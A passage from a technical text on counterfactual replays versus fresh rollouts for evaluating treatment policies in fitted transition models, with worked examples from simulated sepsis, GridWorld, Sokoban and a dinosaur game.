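| GridWorld (0.4) | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Estimating the probabilities had very little downside, except in Aircraft. As in the 2025 tests, the worst-case score favours the policies designed for it. Sepsis is missing because the Gumbel-max baseline would have taken too long to compute.

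The Gumbel-max model also tended to underestimate how many actions had to change, especially in Aircraft and the more predictable GridWorld. A developer who relied on it might blame a failure on one bad decision when two were responsible. In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into a fire. With one change allowed, the best policy sent the agent back towards the start at the second step. Most of the alternative histories avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the policy corrected the step that led into the fire, and more than 60 per cent of the histories reached the goal even under an unfavourable causal model.

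Intervals computed from hospital records would be much wider than these. GridWorld has only 16 squares and four actions, while Ji and colleagues had a far larger model and about a fifth as many episodes. The experiments also relied on the analyst already knowing which transitions were possible. Lally and colleagues say the method can work without this knowledge, but the analyst would then have to assume a minimum probability for any transition that can occur.

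### The price of the assumptions

Stability and monotonicity can't be tested with recorded data, and both can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all infections respond only to antibiotic A and the other half only to antibiotic B. Each drug saves half the patients, and anyone who died on A would have lived on B. Because the survival probability is the same for both drugs, stability implies that switching drugs would not change any patient's outcome. For a patient who died on A, the formulas therefore give a 0 probability of survival on B, when the true probability is 1. Without the assumptions, the range is 0 to 1, which is correct but rules out no value.

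Bodik's evidence of positive correlation suggests that such cases are unusual, but an analyst can't dismiss them, because choosing an antibiotic is a normal part of treating sepsis.

Lally and colleagues justify monotonicity as learning from evidence, because an outcome that could have happened but didn't should not become more credible. They add that an analyst can drop either assumption if an expert rejects it, and they give formulas for using stability alone or neither assumption. In their tests, the assumptions reduced the average interval width only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.138 for sepsis and from 0.646 to 0.552 for the less predictable GridWorld. They conclude that the assumptions do not exclude too many causal models.

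The same figures also support leaving the assumptions out. In the sepsis simulator, dropping both assumptions lowered the average worst-case reward only from 1,640 to 1,630. Aircraft was an exception, where it fell from −104 to −187. Averages also hide individual steps where the conclusion depends entirely on an assumption, as it does for the two antibiotics. An analyst could run the calculation with and without the assumptions and tell the doctor which conclusions depend on them.

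### Long episodes and averages

Narrow intervals at each step can compound into a wide one over a whole trajectory. If the chance of avoiding a complication is between 0.9 and 1 at each of 20 steps, the chance of avoiding it throughout is between 0.12 and 1. Lally and colleagues give this compounding as their main reason for adding assumptions.

The bounds are wide partly because they treat each step separately. The worst case can make a drug effective for a patient at one step and useless for the same patient four hours later. When the probabilities are uncertain, it can also combine values that no single causal model could produce, which Lally and colleagues accept because it keeps the calculation fast. Haugh and Singal instead assume that the dependence between outcomes is the same in every period, because the transition probabilities are too. This rules out such switches, but their bounds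 require polynomial programmes, which are harder to solve.

The intervals also favour whatever the doctors did. Repeating the recorded actions is certain to produce the recorded result, while any other choice is judged by its worst possible result. In the less predictable GridWorld, the cautious policy kept to the recorded actions whenever no alternative was guaranteed to do better. A developer who compares worst cases may therefore reject a policy that is better for most patients.

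Bounds are worse than fresh rollouts for estimating a policy's average reward. In the more predictable GridWorld, the policy that Lally and colleagues evaluated has a true average of 333. With the transition probabilities known exactly, the lower and upper bounds averaged 249 and 387 over 100 recorded episodes. With intervals estimated from 10,000 episodes, they averaged 183 and 398. Fresh rollouts from the correct model would converge on 333, because the average is the same for every compatible SCM.

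### A variable that no interval covers

Bounds over all compatible SCMs don't protect against a transition model that omits an important variable. Suppose a model without glucose gives a 0.95 chance of discharge when treatment stops, and the recorded outcome had a probability of 0.25. Even with no added assumptions, the lower bound on discharge is (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.8. Every compatible SCM then gives the patient at least an 80 per cent chance of discharge, even if low glucose would have made discharge impossible. A doctor might trust this bound more than a single replay because it looks like a guarantee.

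Statistical intervals don't help either, because they account only for having too few records. More records of the same mix of patients would just narrow the interval around 0.95. Lally and colleagues leave hidden variables that affect both treatment and outcome to future work. The allowance for hidden diabetes described earlier is one attempt to deal with a missing variable. When a chart contradicts a bound that needs no added assumptions, the analyst can at least rule out the choice of SCM as the cause, so bounds help locate a fault.

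## When counterfactuals and fresh rollouts give different answers

Fresh rollouts and replays can both estimate the average reward of the policy under test. If the transition model is correct, the two estimates must agree apart from sampling error, so a larger gap is evidence that the model is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the model is correct. In the simulated sepsis study, replays and rollouts overestimated the reward by about the same amount. A Gumbel-max replay also sometimes turns into a fresh rollout partway through.

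### Why the averages agree

Buesing and colleagues proved the general result, and Oberst and Sontag wrote out the version for rewards. Let u be a complete list of the chance events in one episode, with probability p(u). Once u and the policy are fixed, an SCM leaves nothing open, so the policy under test earns a definite reward R(u). The proof has four steps:

1. Changing the policy doesn't change the noise. The average reward of fresh rollouts is therefore Σ p(u) R(u), summed over every possible u.
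2. Under the recorded policy, each u leads to some episode τ. Splitting p(u) by episode gives p(u) = Σ p(τ) p(u | τ), where p(τ) is the probability of τ under the recorded policy.
3. Putting this into the average gives Σ Σ p(τ) p(u | τ) R(u), summed over all u and all τ.
4. Adding up in the other order gives Σ p(τ) [ Σ p(u | τ) R(u) ], with the inner sum over u and the outer sum over τ.

A replay draws its noise from p(u | τ), so the expression in brackets is the average reward over many replays of episode τ. The outer sum averages this over the recorded episodes. This is why, in the threshold example, a chance of 1 for half of the patients and 0.4 for the other half averaged 0.7, the same as for fresh rollouts.

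The same steps work for any group of patients who share a first state, and for any other summary of an episode, such as its length. They also work for every SCM that fits the transition model. Replays therefore add detail about individual episodes but don't change the average. If the model is correct, an analyst who only wants the average gains nothing from them.

Researchers use the result to check their programs in environments where they know the true answer. In their 2025 paper, Lally and colleagues used up to 100 recorded paths through the less predictable GridWorld. Their average lower and upper bounds enclosed the true return, and the Gumbel-max average came close to it. With a million episodes, their 2026 bounds for the more predictable GridWorld averaged 241 and 389, enclosing the true value of 333. A fair-sized mistake could go unnoticed in an interval about 150 points wide, so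 the single Gumbel-max figure is the more demanding check.

### Turning agreement into a test

The proof uses p(τ), the model's probability of each recorded episode. An analyst who averages over real records instead uses how often each episode actually occurred. If those frequencies differ from the model's probabilities, the two averages can also differ.

Suppose the model in the threshold example still gives A a 50 per cent chance of working, but 80 per cent of the patients who received A improved. Fresh rollouts under B ignore the records and give 0.70. Replays give

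0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88.

The gap of 0.18 shows that the model and the data disagree. It doesn't show which estimate is right, because several mistakes could have produced it:

- The model may have the wrong threshold for A. If A really works whenever U is below 0.8 and the threshold for B is correct, then B helps 70 per cent of patients and the fresh rollouts are right.
- Both thresholds may be correct, but the recorded patients may be healthier than the model assumes. If 80 per cent of them have U below 0.5, and U is otherwise spread evenly on each side of 0.5, then B would help 88 per cent of them and the replays are right.
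- The model may underestimate both drugs. If A works below 0.8 and B works for everybody, both estimates are too low.

For a single decision, the size of the gap follows from a short formula. Let q_i be the recorded frequency of outcome i, p_i its probability in the model, and c_i the average reward in replays of patients who had that outcome. Then

gap = Σ (q_i − p_i) c_i.

Here the gap is 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.18. The gap depends on the SCM because the c_i do. In the table, the data and transition model stay the same, and only the rule that links A to B changes.

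| Rule linking A and B | Chance under B after A worked | Chance under B after A failed | Replay average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B works if U is below 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.88 | +0.18 |
| B works if U is above 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | −0.18 |
| Separate noise for A and B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |

The sign of the gap therefore does not show whether the model is too optimistic. With separate noise, the gap disappears even though the model's prediction for A is off by 30 percentage points. Comparing the predicted 50 per cent with the recorded 80 per cent would reveal the error under any of these rules. The gap measures how much the disagreement changes the estimate for the policy under test, given the chosen SCM.

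Small gaps can also arise by chance. If the model is correct and the analyst replays 100 patients who received A, the replay average has a standard error of 0.03. A gap of up to about 0.06 would then be unsurprising.

Comparing the noise itself avoids some of the dependence on c_i. Step 2 of the proof implies that noise inferred from many records should, when pooled, have the same distribution as freshly drawn noise. In the threshold example, 80 per cent of the inferred values of U lie below 0.5, compared with only half of fresh draws. Buesing and colleagues made a related comparison for a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and the main source of chance is the starting layout. They plotted compressed versions of their model's layouts against those of real ones. Without any observations of a game, the model put much of its probability where there were few or no real layouts.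 Given all 50 steps of a recorded game, it matched the real layouts very well.

### A gap without a faulty model

The proof also assumes that the noise did not influence the doctors' choice of actions. If doctors gave A mainly to patients who looked robust, 80 per cent of those patients could improve even though A would help only half of all patients. A model based on a randomised trial would correctly predict 50 per cent, but the replays of the hospital records would still differ from its rollouts.

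Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, address this problem for simulators that predict how a real process responds to interventions. They argue that observational records cannot certify such a simulator without assumptions that may be doubtful, such as that no hidden causes affect both treatment and outcome, but that records can still prove it wrong. Suppose a simulator predicts that 50 per cent of a group of 100 patients would improve if all of them received treatment A. The records show that 90 of them received A and 72 of those improved. Even if A would have failed for the other 10, at least 72 per cent of the group would have improved on it, so the prediction is wrong however the doctors chose whom to treat. If only 50 patients had received A and 40 of those had improved, the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent,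 and the records could not rule out the prediction.

Cornish and colleagues built a test for simulators that stays valid when there are hidden causes. They used it with MIMIC-III records to check how the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, models sepsis. The test raises fewer false alarms but also detects fewer errors, so a simulator can pass it and still be wrong.

### Errors that leave no gap

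Analysts in this field build most models by counting transitions in the same episodes they later replay. If 80 of 100 patients improved after A, the analyst sets the model's probability of improvement to 0.8. Every q_i then equals p_i, and for a single decision the gap is zero. This agreement is not evidence that 80 per cent is the true rate or that the patients' states include everything that matters.

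Counterfactuals and fresh rollouts can agree and both be wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients received treatment A, and the model describes them perfectly, but only ten received treatment B. Seven of the ten improved by chance, although B works for 40 per cent of patients. The model therefore gives B a 0.7 probability of success, and so do both fresh rollouts under B and counterfactual replays that give B to the patients who received A. Checking the model against the ten patients who received B wouldn't reveal the error, because its estimate for B was fitted to them. Developers most need to find this kind of error because a policy under test departs from the doctors' practice by choosing actions like B.

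A hidden variable can have the same effect. The fitted model in the sepsis study reproduced how often patients went home under the recorded policy, but the missing glucose readings distorted its predictions for the policy being tested, in both replays and rollouts.

#### Dependence between steps

Fitting the model by counting transitions doesn't guarantee that counterfactuals and fresh rollouts will agree over a whole episode. The fitted model matches the frequency of each transition over all visits to a state, but it assumes that chance events at different steps are independent. Real patients have lasting traits that can make these events dependent.

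Suppose every patient in the records received two courses of a drug, with a break in between. After the break, the model treats all the patients as being in the same state. Because of an unrecorded trait, half of them responded both times and half responded neither time. The model correctly estimates a 50 per cent response rate for each course. A new policy gives the same drug but sends patients home as soon as they respond. In fresh rollouts, half go home after the first course and half of the rest after the second, for a total of 75 per cent. In the replays, patients who didn't respond to the first course get the same treatment as in the record and again don't respond, so only 50 per cent go home. The 25-point gap reveals that the model is missing a trait, even though it fits every step.

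Dependence can also be too weak to notice in an average. In the sepsis study, the replay and rollout estimates were similar despite the hidden diabetes. Examining the noise within each episode is a more direct way to detect dependence. In the blood-pressure model, one noise value below −2 is unremarkable, since about 2 per cent of draws are that low. Four in a row for one patient would have less than a one in three million chance of occurring, so the model is probably missing something about her.

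The timing of events can reveal errors in the same way. Data preparation for the AI Clinician had placed endings at step 20, but Ji and colleagues found that its transition model spread them over the whole stay. In the records used to build such a model, stays don't end in the early steps, and Gumbel-max replays keep this pattern. Fresh rollouts don't, so an analyst could detect the fault by comparing the lengths of the replays and the rollouts. If the policy under test is the doctors' own, each replay repeats its record, and the comparison becomes the check that Ji and colleagues carried out.

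#### Held-out episodes

An analyst can fit the model to some episodes and replay others. The model's frequencies then no longer match those in the replayed episodes by construction, so errors from small samples can show up. For example, if all five patients who received a treatment in the fitting data survived, the model gives survival a probability of 1. The mismatch is obvious if only 16 of 20 held-out patients who received that treatment survived.

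Replay also fails for the four deaths. The model gives them a probability of zero, so no noise values could have produced them, and a rejection sampler looking for such values would run forever. An analyst who drops these episodes without saying so discards the strongest evidence against the model. In their 2026 experiments, Lally and colleagues avoided zeros by giving every transition known to be possible a probability of at least 0.01 in most environments and 0.0001 for sepsis.

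Setting a small minimum probability lets the replay run, but the model's error then looks like very bad luck. Suppose the model gives death a probability of 0.0001 under the treatment a patient received and 0.05 under the alternative. If the patient died, a two-outcome Gumbel-max replay predicts certain death under the alternative, because counterfactual stability doesn't allow a death to become a survival when the modelled risk of death rises. But the true risk under the treatment received might have been 0.2, and the alternative could then have been much safer.

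Held-out episodes come from the same hospital and doctors and are coded the same way, so they lack any variable missing from the training data and contain few examples of treatments that doctors seldom choose. Oberst and Sontag used separate episodes only for importance weighting. With them, the average estimate was closer to the true reward but still too high.

#### Bootstrap intervals

An analyst can use the *bootstrap* to check whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. This method draws a new set of episodes from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the estimate, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results gives an interval. Bootstrapping the difference between the two averages is a better way to test the gap than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

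Oberst and Sontag computed intervals for their replay estimates from 100 bootstrap samples of the same 1,000 episodes. The intervals were wider when they repeated the whole experiment 100 times with newly recorded episodes, and they attribute the increase to variation that bootstrapping alone doesn't capture. Each new set of episodes produces a different transition model and policy, while resampling the replayed episodes leaves both unchanged.

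Refitting the model to each bootstrap sample would help only with events that the records contain. If all five recipients of a treatment survived, every bootstrap sample of them contains only survivors, and the bootstrap interval for the survival rate runs from 1 to 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data runs from 0.48 to 1. Even a correctly calculated interval describes only how much an estimate varies. In the repeated sepsis experiments with hidden variables, the 95 per cent ranges for the fresh-rollout estimates and the true rewards did not overlap.

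### When a replay becomes a fresh rollout

The gap concerns averages. For one patient, a replay and a fresh rollout should usually differ, since the replay uses that patient's outcomes. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* shows that this difference disappears at a step of a Gumbel-max replay when the recorded state and action share no possible next state with the replayed ones. The counterfactual probabilities at that step then equal the transition model's ordinary probabilities, so the record has no influence on it.

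The proof follows from how the program infers Gumbel noise. A recorded transition gives no information about the noise for next states that were impossible in that transition. If the replay can move only to such states, all the noise it uses has the same distribution as freshly sampled noise.

Suppose a recorded patient in intensive care has a 95 per cent chance of remaining critical and a 5 per cent chance of dying, and dies. In the replay, earlier treatment went better and the patient is on an ordinary ward, with a 60 per cent chance of going home and a 40 per cent chance of staying. The death was very bad luck, but it gives information only about the noise for "critical" and "dead", so the patient on the ward still has a 60 per cent chance of going home, as in a fresh rollout.

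This result comes from the Gumbel-max model, not from the data. Another SCM could use a single number U between 0 and 1, with values above 0.95 leading to death under the observed action and values above 0.6 leading to staying on the ward under the counterfactual action. The patient who died would then be certain to stay on the ward in the counterfactual. The bounds that Lally and colleagues derive for state-action pairs with no shared next states allow this patient any chance of going home from 0 to 1. For a patient who remained critical, the range is 0.58 to 0.63. A common outcome contains little information about luck, so every SCM stays close to 0.6, but after a rare outcome, 0.6 follows only from the Gumbel-max assumption.

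Even when the record and the replay share a possible next state, the record may have little influence on the replay. Suppose the recorded action led to X or Y with equal probability, and the patient reached Y. If the replayed action leads to Y with probability 0.01 and to Z with probability 0.99, the record raises the chance of Y only from 0.01 to 0.02. If the recorded outcome was certain, observing it gives no information about the noise, so the replay is a fresh rollout at that step. This is always the case after a death, because a dead patient stays dead with probability 1.

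*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* defines influence by whether the two state-action pairs share a possible next state. A program can check this directly from the transition model, which avoids the error of estimating counterfactual probabilities from Gumbel samples. But the result can depend on how the analyst handles rare events. In a model with 716 patient states, a pair with 20 recorded transitions has at most 20 observed next states, so two pairs may share none only because there are few records. If the analyst adds a tiny probability to every transition, all pairs share every next state, but the actual influence barely increases.

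### Influence over several steps

If a replay had to share a possible next state with the record at every step, it could hardly depart from the record. In the paper's toy decision process, this rule permits only the recorded path and one alternative. The paper therefore introduces *k-step influence*. A state and action in the replay satisfy it if some k-step path from them includes at least one step that the record influences. In the toy process, k = 2 allows more paths and k = 3 allows them all.

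The condition requires only that such a path exists, even if the replay has just a 1 per cent chance of taking it. The definition also treats influence as present, without checking, when k or fewer steps of the record remain. If k exceeds the length of the record, the definition therefore imposes no restriction.

To find good alternative actions that meet the condition, a program removes parts of the counterfactual decision process:

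1. For each recorded step, list every next state that was possible from the recorded state and action, and merge the lists.
2. Search backwards through the transition model for all states that can reach a listed state within k steps.
3. Keep the transitions between these states, with their counterfactual probabilities, and put back all transitions in the final steps, where the definition takes influence for granted.
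4. Delete states that the replay cannot reach, states with no way out, and actions that have any chance of leading outside the remaining set.
5. Use dynamic programming to find the policy with the highest average reward that changes at most m of the recorded actions.

The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and transitions, but merging the lists in step 1 discards the timing. The definition compares a replay with the record at the same step, while the program will accept a state at step 8 because it was possible in the record at step 2.

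The pruning can make the problem much smaller. The table gives the number of states left for different values of k, with a state counted separately at each time step. The sepsis figures are for a path that ended in catastrophe.

| Environment | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 10 | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 182 | 192 |
| Epidemic | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | – | 19,355 |
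| Sepsis | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 5,884 | 6,996 |

With k = 1, only the recorded path is left in all three.

### What the experiments show about influence

The grid world again has a goal and a hazard. The recorded path has 11 steps and falls into the hazard at step 3. For k up to 6, no policy improves on the recorded path. From k = 7, the agent can reach the goal and earn the highest possible value. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* presents these successful paths as still influenced by the recorded path.

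That is hard to accept for most of their length. With k = 7 and an 11-step record, every step from step 4 onwards counts as influenced by definition. The recorded agent was already stuck in the hazard by then, so its transitions were certain and provide no information about luck. After step 3, the replay is therefore an ordinary simulation.

The epidemic experiment has a similar problem. It starts with nine healthy people, one infected person and 20 doses of vaccine. At each of seven steps, the policy can vaccinate a healthy person, vaccinate the infected one or do nothing, and vaccination removes a person from the population at risk. The reward is minus the number of infected people. The recorded policy always does nothing. Results improved steadily as k and the number of permitted changes rose. The paper concludes that policies can do much better while staying highly influenced by the record.

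However, each state includes the number of doses left, which is always 20 in the record. After one vaccination it is 19 or lower, and it never goes back up. This means no state that follows a vaccination was possible at any step of the record, so from that point on the Gumbel-max replay is a fresh rollout. The pruned process can allow vaccinations only in the final steps, where the definition doesn't check for influence. Raising k lets vaccinations start earlier, which would explain why fewer people become infected. With no restriction, the policy vaccinates the one infected person at the first step and the epidemic ends.

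The sepsis experiment used Oberst and Sontag's simulator with 10-step paths and a wider scale of rewards. When the recorded patient had neither died nor gone home by the end, k = 3 was enough to reach the best possible value, because the best policy stayed close to the record. After a catastrophe, improvement required a large k, because a patient's outcome in the simulator depends heavily on the first few treatments, and changing those leads far from the recorded states. The record therefore has the least influence after a catastrophe, when a doctor would most like to know whether the patient could have been saved.

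The problem with the dose count in the epidemic model can arise in other models too. Gottesman and colleagues suggested that a patient's state may need to include the cumulative dose of a drug. This could improve the transition model's predictions, but a patient who received a different dose could never return to a recorded state. A Gumbel-max replay would therefore stop carrying over the patient's luck from the record after the first change of treatment.

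Something close to this may have happened in the original sepsis study. The fitted model had 144 states, but three vital signs with at most three levels each give no more than 27 combinations. The state may also have recorded which of the three treatments were running, since 18 combinations of vital signs times eight of treatments make 144. If so, two different treatment combinations could never lead to the same next state, except an end state such as death. The replays of the patient with low glucose would then have used very little of her recorded luck once the policy stopped treatment, and fresh rollouts started at that step would have looked much the same.

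### Reading the late part of a replay

A replay repeats the patient's record exactly until the actions differ. Later on, it may consist largely of simulated events, even though a plot shows both parts as the same line. Oberst and Sontag object to fresh rollouts because a simulated patient may have better luck, and that objection then also applies to the late part of their own replays. If a patient who died in the record recovers at step 12 of one replay, the doctor can't tell from that replay whether the new treatment or a new draw of noise was responsible.

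An analyst can show the difference by marking each step with the distance between its counterfactual probabilities and the transition model's ordinary ones. Where that distance is near zero, the doctor should read the event as a prediction about any patient in that state who receives that treatment. An absurd event at such a step can still expose an error in the model, but it may just be a rare draw, so the analyst should simulate many continuations from the same state and see how often it occurs.

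The record can also regain influence over a replay that has diverged from it. If the replay returns to the recorded state at the same step and the policy picks the recorded action, the next state is certain to be the recorded one. A patient's outcomes could be newly sampled for several steps before the patient has the drug reaction from the chart. The marks therefore need to cover every step, because a single line where the replay leaves the record would be misleading.

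The test of averages also becomes weaker when the recorded episode loses its influence on the replay. A step where the replay draws what amounts to new noise adds nothing to the gap between the replay and fresh-rollout averages, even if the model's probabilities at that step are badly wrong. In long episodes where the policy soon departs from the doctors' treatment, replays and fresh rollouts may agree mainly because they have become the same simulation.

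## Which method is more accurate when the model is wrong

A gap between the replay average and the fresh-rollout average shows that something is wrong, but not which average is more accurate. Buesing and colleagues expect the replay average to be more accurate in many cases. A replay takes its noise from real episodes, so it can compensate when the model's own noise is unrealistic. Whether this works depends on which part of the model is wrong.

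### Right rules, wrong noise

An SCM can be wrong about the noise distribution or about the function f that turns a state, an action and the noise into the next state. A fresh rollout relies on both. A replay relies less on the model's noise distribution because it infers the noise from the records, but it uses f twice, once to infer the noise and once to compute the new outcome. Buesing and colleagues therefore expect replays to do better when f is accurate and the noise distribution is hard to learn.

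In the threshold example, fresh rollouts gave B a success rate of 0.70 and replays gave 0.88. If the thresholds (0.5 for A and 0.7 for B) are correct and only the model's noise distribution is wrong, B's true success rate depends on the 20 per cent of patients who did not improve under A. It ranges from 0.80, if they all have U above 0.7, to 1.00, if they all have U below 0.7. The replay estimate is closer to the truth throughout this range, but it is rarely exact, because a failure under A shows only that U was above 0.5.

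Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Look Back* that the correction is complete when only one noise value could have produced each recorded outcome. Suppose a model draws its noise from a bell curve, but all its predictions would be correct with a different distribution. Fresh rollouts are wrong because they use the bell curve. A replay finds the noise value that f needs to produce the recorded outcome, then puts it back into f with a different action. It never draws from the bell curve, so the wrong distribution has no effect. Its counterfactuals are exact for one SCM that fits the real process, though other SCMs may fit it too.

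### Sokoban with hidden levels

Buesing and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The agent can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Their levels were 10-by-10 grids with three boxes and three targets, and each episode lasted 50 steps. The agent gained a point for pushing a box onto a target, lost one for pushing it off, and earned 10 more for solving the level. To hide most of the level, they made each tile look empty with probability 0.9 at every step, except in a small window around the agent.

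Buesing and colleagues gave the model the true rules for movement, observations and rewards, so it only had to learn the distribution of starting levels. For fresh rollouts, a neural network generated levels from scratch. For replays, other networks inferred the level from the first 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps, or all 50, of a recorded episode in which the agent had moved at random. They then used the levels to estimate the performance of three policies that ranged from almost perfect to almost random.

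Fresh rollouts gave large errors for all three policies because many of the generated levels were malformed or impossible for any policy to solve, whereas every real level had a solution. The error fell as the networks used more of each recorded episode, and estimates based on full episodes were accurate. Importance weighting was off by more than 80 per cent because the random agent behaved so differently from the policies.

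The full replays' success is less surprising given how much of each level the records contain. If a wall is visible at only 10 per cent of steps, the chance that it has appeared at least once is 41 per cent after 5 steps, 88 per cent after 20 and 99.5 per cent after 50. By the end of an episode, the records cover almost the entire level, and the network only needs to reconstruct it. The experiment therefore shows that testing a policy on real levels is better than testing it on badly generated ones. Fresh rollouts can have the same advantage when the starting states are in the records. Ji and colleagues, for example, started their sepsis rollouts from real patients' first states.

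During training, the networks also had access to the true levels, which would not be available outside a simulator, as well as the partly hidden observations. Buesing and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether a model can learn to infer the noise well enough without the true levels. They warn that poor inference could attribute a bad result to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, making other actions look too good.

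A transition model fitted to hospital records has nearly the opposite problem. In the Gumbel-max model, the noise always has the same standard distribution, and the estimated probabilities are part of the rules, f. If the estimated chance that a rare treatment works is too high, f is wrong, and the Sokoban result gives little reason to expect replays to correct it.

### Errors that cancel

Replays can correct some errors in f too. This is easiest to see with a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, where the noise is the difference between the recorded value and the prediction. Let μ(a) be the true average pressure after dose a, and let the model predict μ(a) + e(a), where e(a) is its error. A patient who received dose a had a pressure of μ(a) + u, where u is her real luck. The replay infers a residual of u − e(a) and adds it to the model's prediction for another dose, a′:

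replay = μ(a′) + e(a′) + u − e(a).

If her luck would have been the same under both doses, her true pressure would have been μ(a′) + u. The errors are therefore

replay error = e(a′) − e(a),

error of the fresh-rollout average = e(a′).

An error that is the same for both doses cancels in the replay but remains in the fresh rollouts. The replay has the smaller error when e(a) has the same sign as e(a′) and less than twice its magnitude.

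In the earlier blood-pressure example, the model predicted 70 for the dose given and 78 for the larger dose, and the recorded pressure was 62. For the larger dose, the replay gives 70 and fresh rollouts average 78. The table compares these two figures with the truth if some of the model's predictions are 5 too high.

| Predictions that are 5 too high | Replay | Patient's true pressure on the larger dose | Fresh-rollout average | True average on the larger dose |
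|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses | 70 | 70 | 78 | 73 |
| Larger dose only | 70 | 65 | 78 | 73 |
| Recorded dose only | 70 | 75 | 78 | 78 |

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) applies this method to models that predict what a camera will see. The method adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the recorded outcome. In four simulators, the resulting predictions explained 86–96 per cent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46 per cent, with no change to the models. We should expect some improvement, because a prediction that ignores the recorded outcome can't account for the chance events that affected it. The test measures accuracy for individual outcomes, not for a policy's average reward.

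Errors can also cancel in fresh rollouts. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) splits a model's error in predicting reward into a part that depends only on the situation and a part that also depends on the action. The first part cancels when an analyst compares two plans in the same simulated situations. An analyst with no replays can therefore subtract the model's estimate for the recorded policy from its estimate for the policy under test. But this corrects little in a model fitted by counting, because its rollouts under the recorded policy already reproduce the recorded average. Almost all of its error for the policy under test comes from the change in actions.

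### Errors carried along as luck

A model's average error is normally small for doctors' usual treatments and larger for the rare ones that a learned policy favours. In the formula, e(a) is then near zero and e(a′) is large, so almost all the error remains in the replay. This fits the simulated sepsis study, where replays and fresh rollouts were about equally optimistic.

A hidden variable may affect the outcome under only one action. In that simulator, glucose affects discharge only once treatment has stopped. The recorded steps during treatment therefore give little evidence about glucose, and we can't tell from the inferred noise that a patient is unfit to leave when the policy stops treatment.

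A replay can also be wrong where fresh rollouts are right. In the last row of the table, the model is correct about the larger dose but overestimates the effect of the recorded one. The replay attributes this overestimate to bad luck and subtracts it from a correct prediction. If the model predicts the *change* in pressure at each step and makes this mistake every time, the errors add up. After four steps, the replay is 20 points too low, while fresh rollouts are right on average. A doctor reading the replay would see the patient going into shock on a dose that works and might reject a good policy. If the model had instead underestimated the effect of the recorded dose, the replay would attribute the difference to good luck and make the new policy look too good.

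Cancellation also fails when luck multiplies the effect of an action instead of adding to it. Suppose the model predicts that the recorded dose will raise a patient's pressure by 8 and a double dose will raise it by 16, but she absorbs only half the drug, so the recorded dose raises it by 4. The replay subtracts the same 4 from the double-dose prediction and gives a rise of 12, when the true figure is 8. Fresh rollouts predict 16, so the replay is still closer.

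*Counterfactual World Models* lists disturbances of this kind, along with sudden jumps in the outcome, among the cases where its method fails. For smooth systems in which actions and disturbances act as separate forces, it proves a bound on the error relative to the variance of the disturbance. This bound shrinks with the square of the step length, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. The bound is therefore more useful for a robot that updates its movements many times a second than for a sepsis model with four-hour steps, which give a vasopressor time to take full effect.

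### Learning to change a recorded outcome

Kim and colleagues suggest that replays might also be more accurate because it may be easier to learn how an action changes a known outcome than to predict the whole outcome. Their ordinary model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their counterfactual model also receives a recorded transition (a state, an action and the state that followed).

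Some counterfactual models are trained on pairs of outcomes that result from different actions but the same chance events. These models have a proven error bound that doesn't depend on how complicated the noise is. An ordinary model has to learn the noise distribution, so its worst-case error can be much larger. One theorem guarantees that the paired models have an advantage when chance can change the next state far more than a different action can. For the first step of an episode and a choice among 1,000 candidate models, the guarantee requires the ratio of these two effects to be at least about 39. The paired models can also have an advantage at lower ratios, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

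In the simplest experiment, a program receives a number c between −10 and 10 and chooses a number a from the same range. A random number u is then drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reward is σ² − (c − a − u)². The best choice is always a = c, but a large u can give a good choice a low reward. An ordinary model has to learn the full distribution of possible results, while a counterfactual model can start from the recorded result and add the difference between the recorded choice and the alternative.

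Kim and colleagues trained small ordinary and counterfactual networks on the same 4,096 pairs and used their predictions to improve a policy. They measured how far each model distorted the policy's updates, relative to the size of the correct update. When σ was 0.1, the distortion was negligible for both models (0.004 for the ordinary model and 0.002 for the counterfactual). When σ was 60, the ordinary model's distortion was 1.79 times the size of the correct update, while the counterfactual model's was only 0.003 times.

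In another version, up to 60 programs play at once and all receive a reward based on their combined errors. Each has access only to its own number, so the other programs' choices act as noise. An ordinary model must predict the others' contributions, while a counterfactual model starts from a recorded total that already includes them. The counterfactual models were again easier to learn. Kim and colleagues' learning algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back, used these models to outperform an earlier method that estimates luck in hindsight, given the same number of real interactions.

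#### The dinosaur game

Paired outcomes are rarely available outside a simulator, so Kim and colleagues also tried a method that needs only ordinary records. They used Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur stands, jumps or ducks to avoid cacti and birds. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture, to generate the next frame from earlier frames and an action. The model starts from new noise for a fresh rollout. To generate a counterfactual, it first runs backwards from a recorded frame to find that frame's noise, then generates a new frame from the same noise with a different action.

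Both methods use the same trained model, so this is close to a direct comparison of replays with fresh rollouts. The table shows frame quality and the performance of policies trained with each method, averaged over 15 training runs.

| Measure | Noise from the record | New noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error when recreating the recorded frame (pixel scale 0–255) | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Error in newly appearing obstacles (same scale) | 2.34 | 9.57 |
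| Difference from real frames overall (FID, lower is better) | 15.94 | 37.72 |
| Obstacles hit by the trained policy | 3.77% | 7.89% |
| Average number of decisions before a collision | 109.0 | 97.5 |

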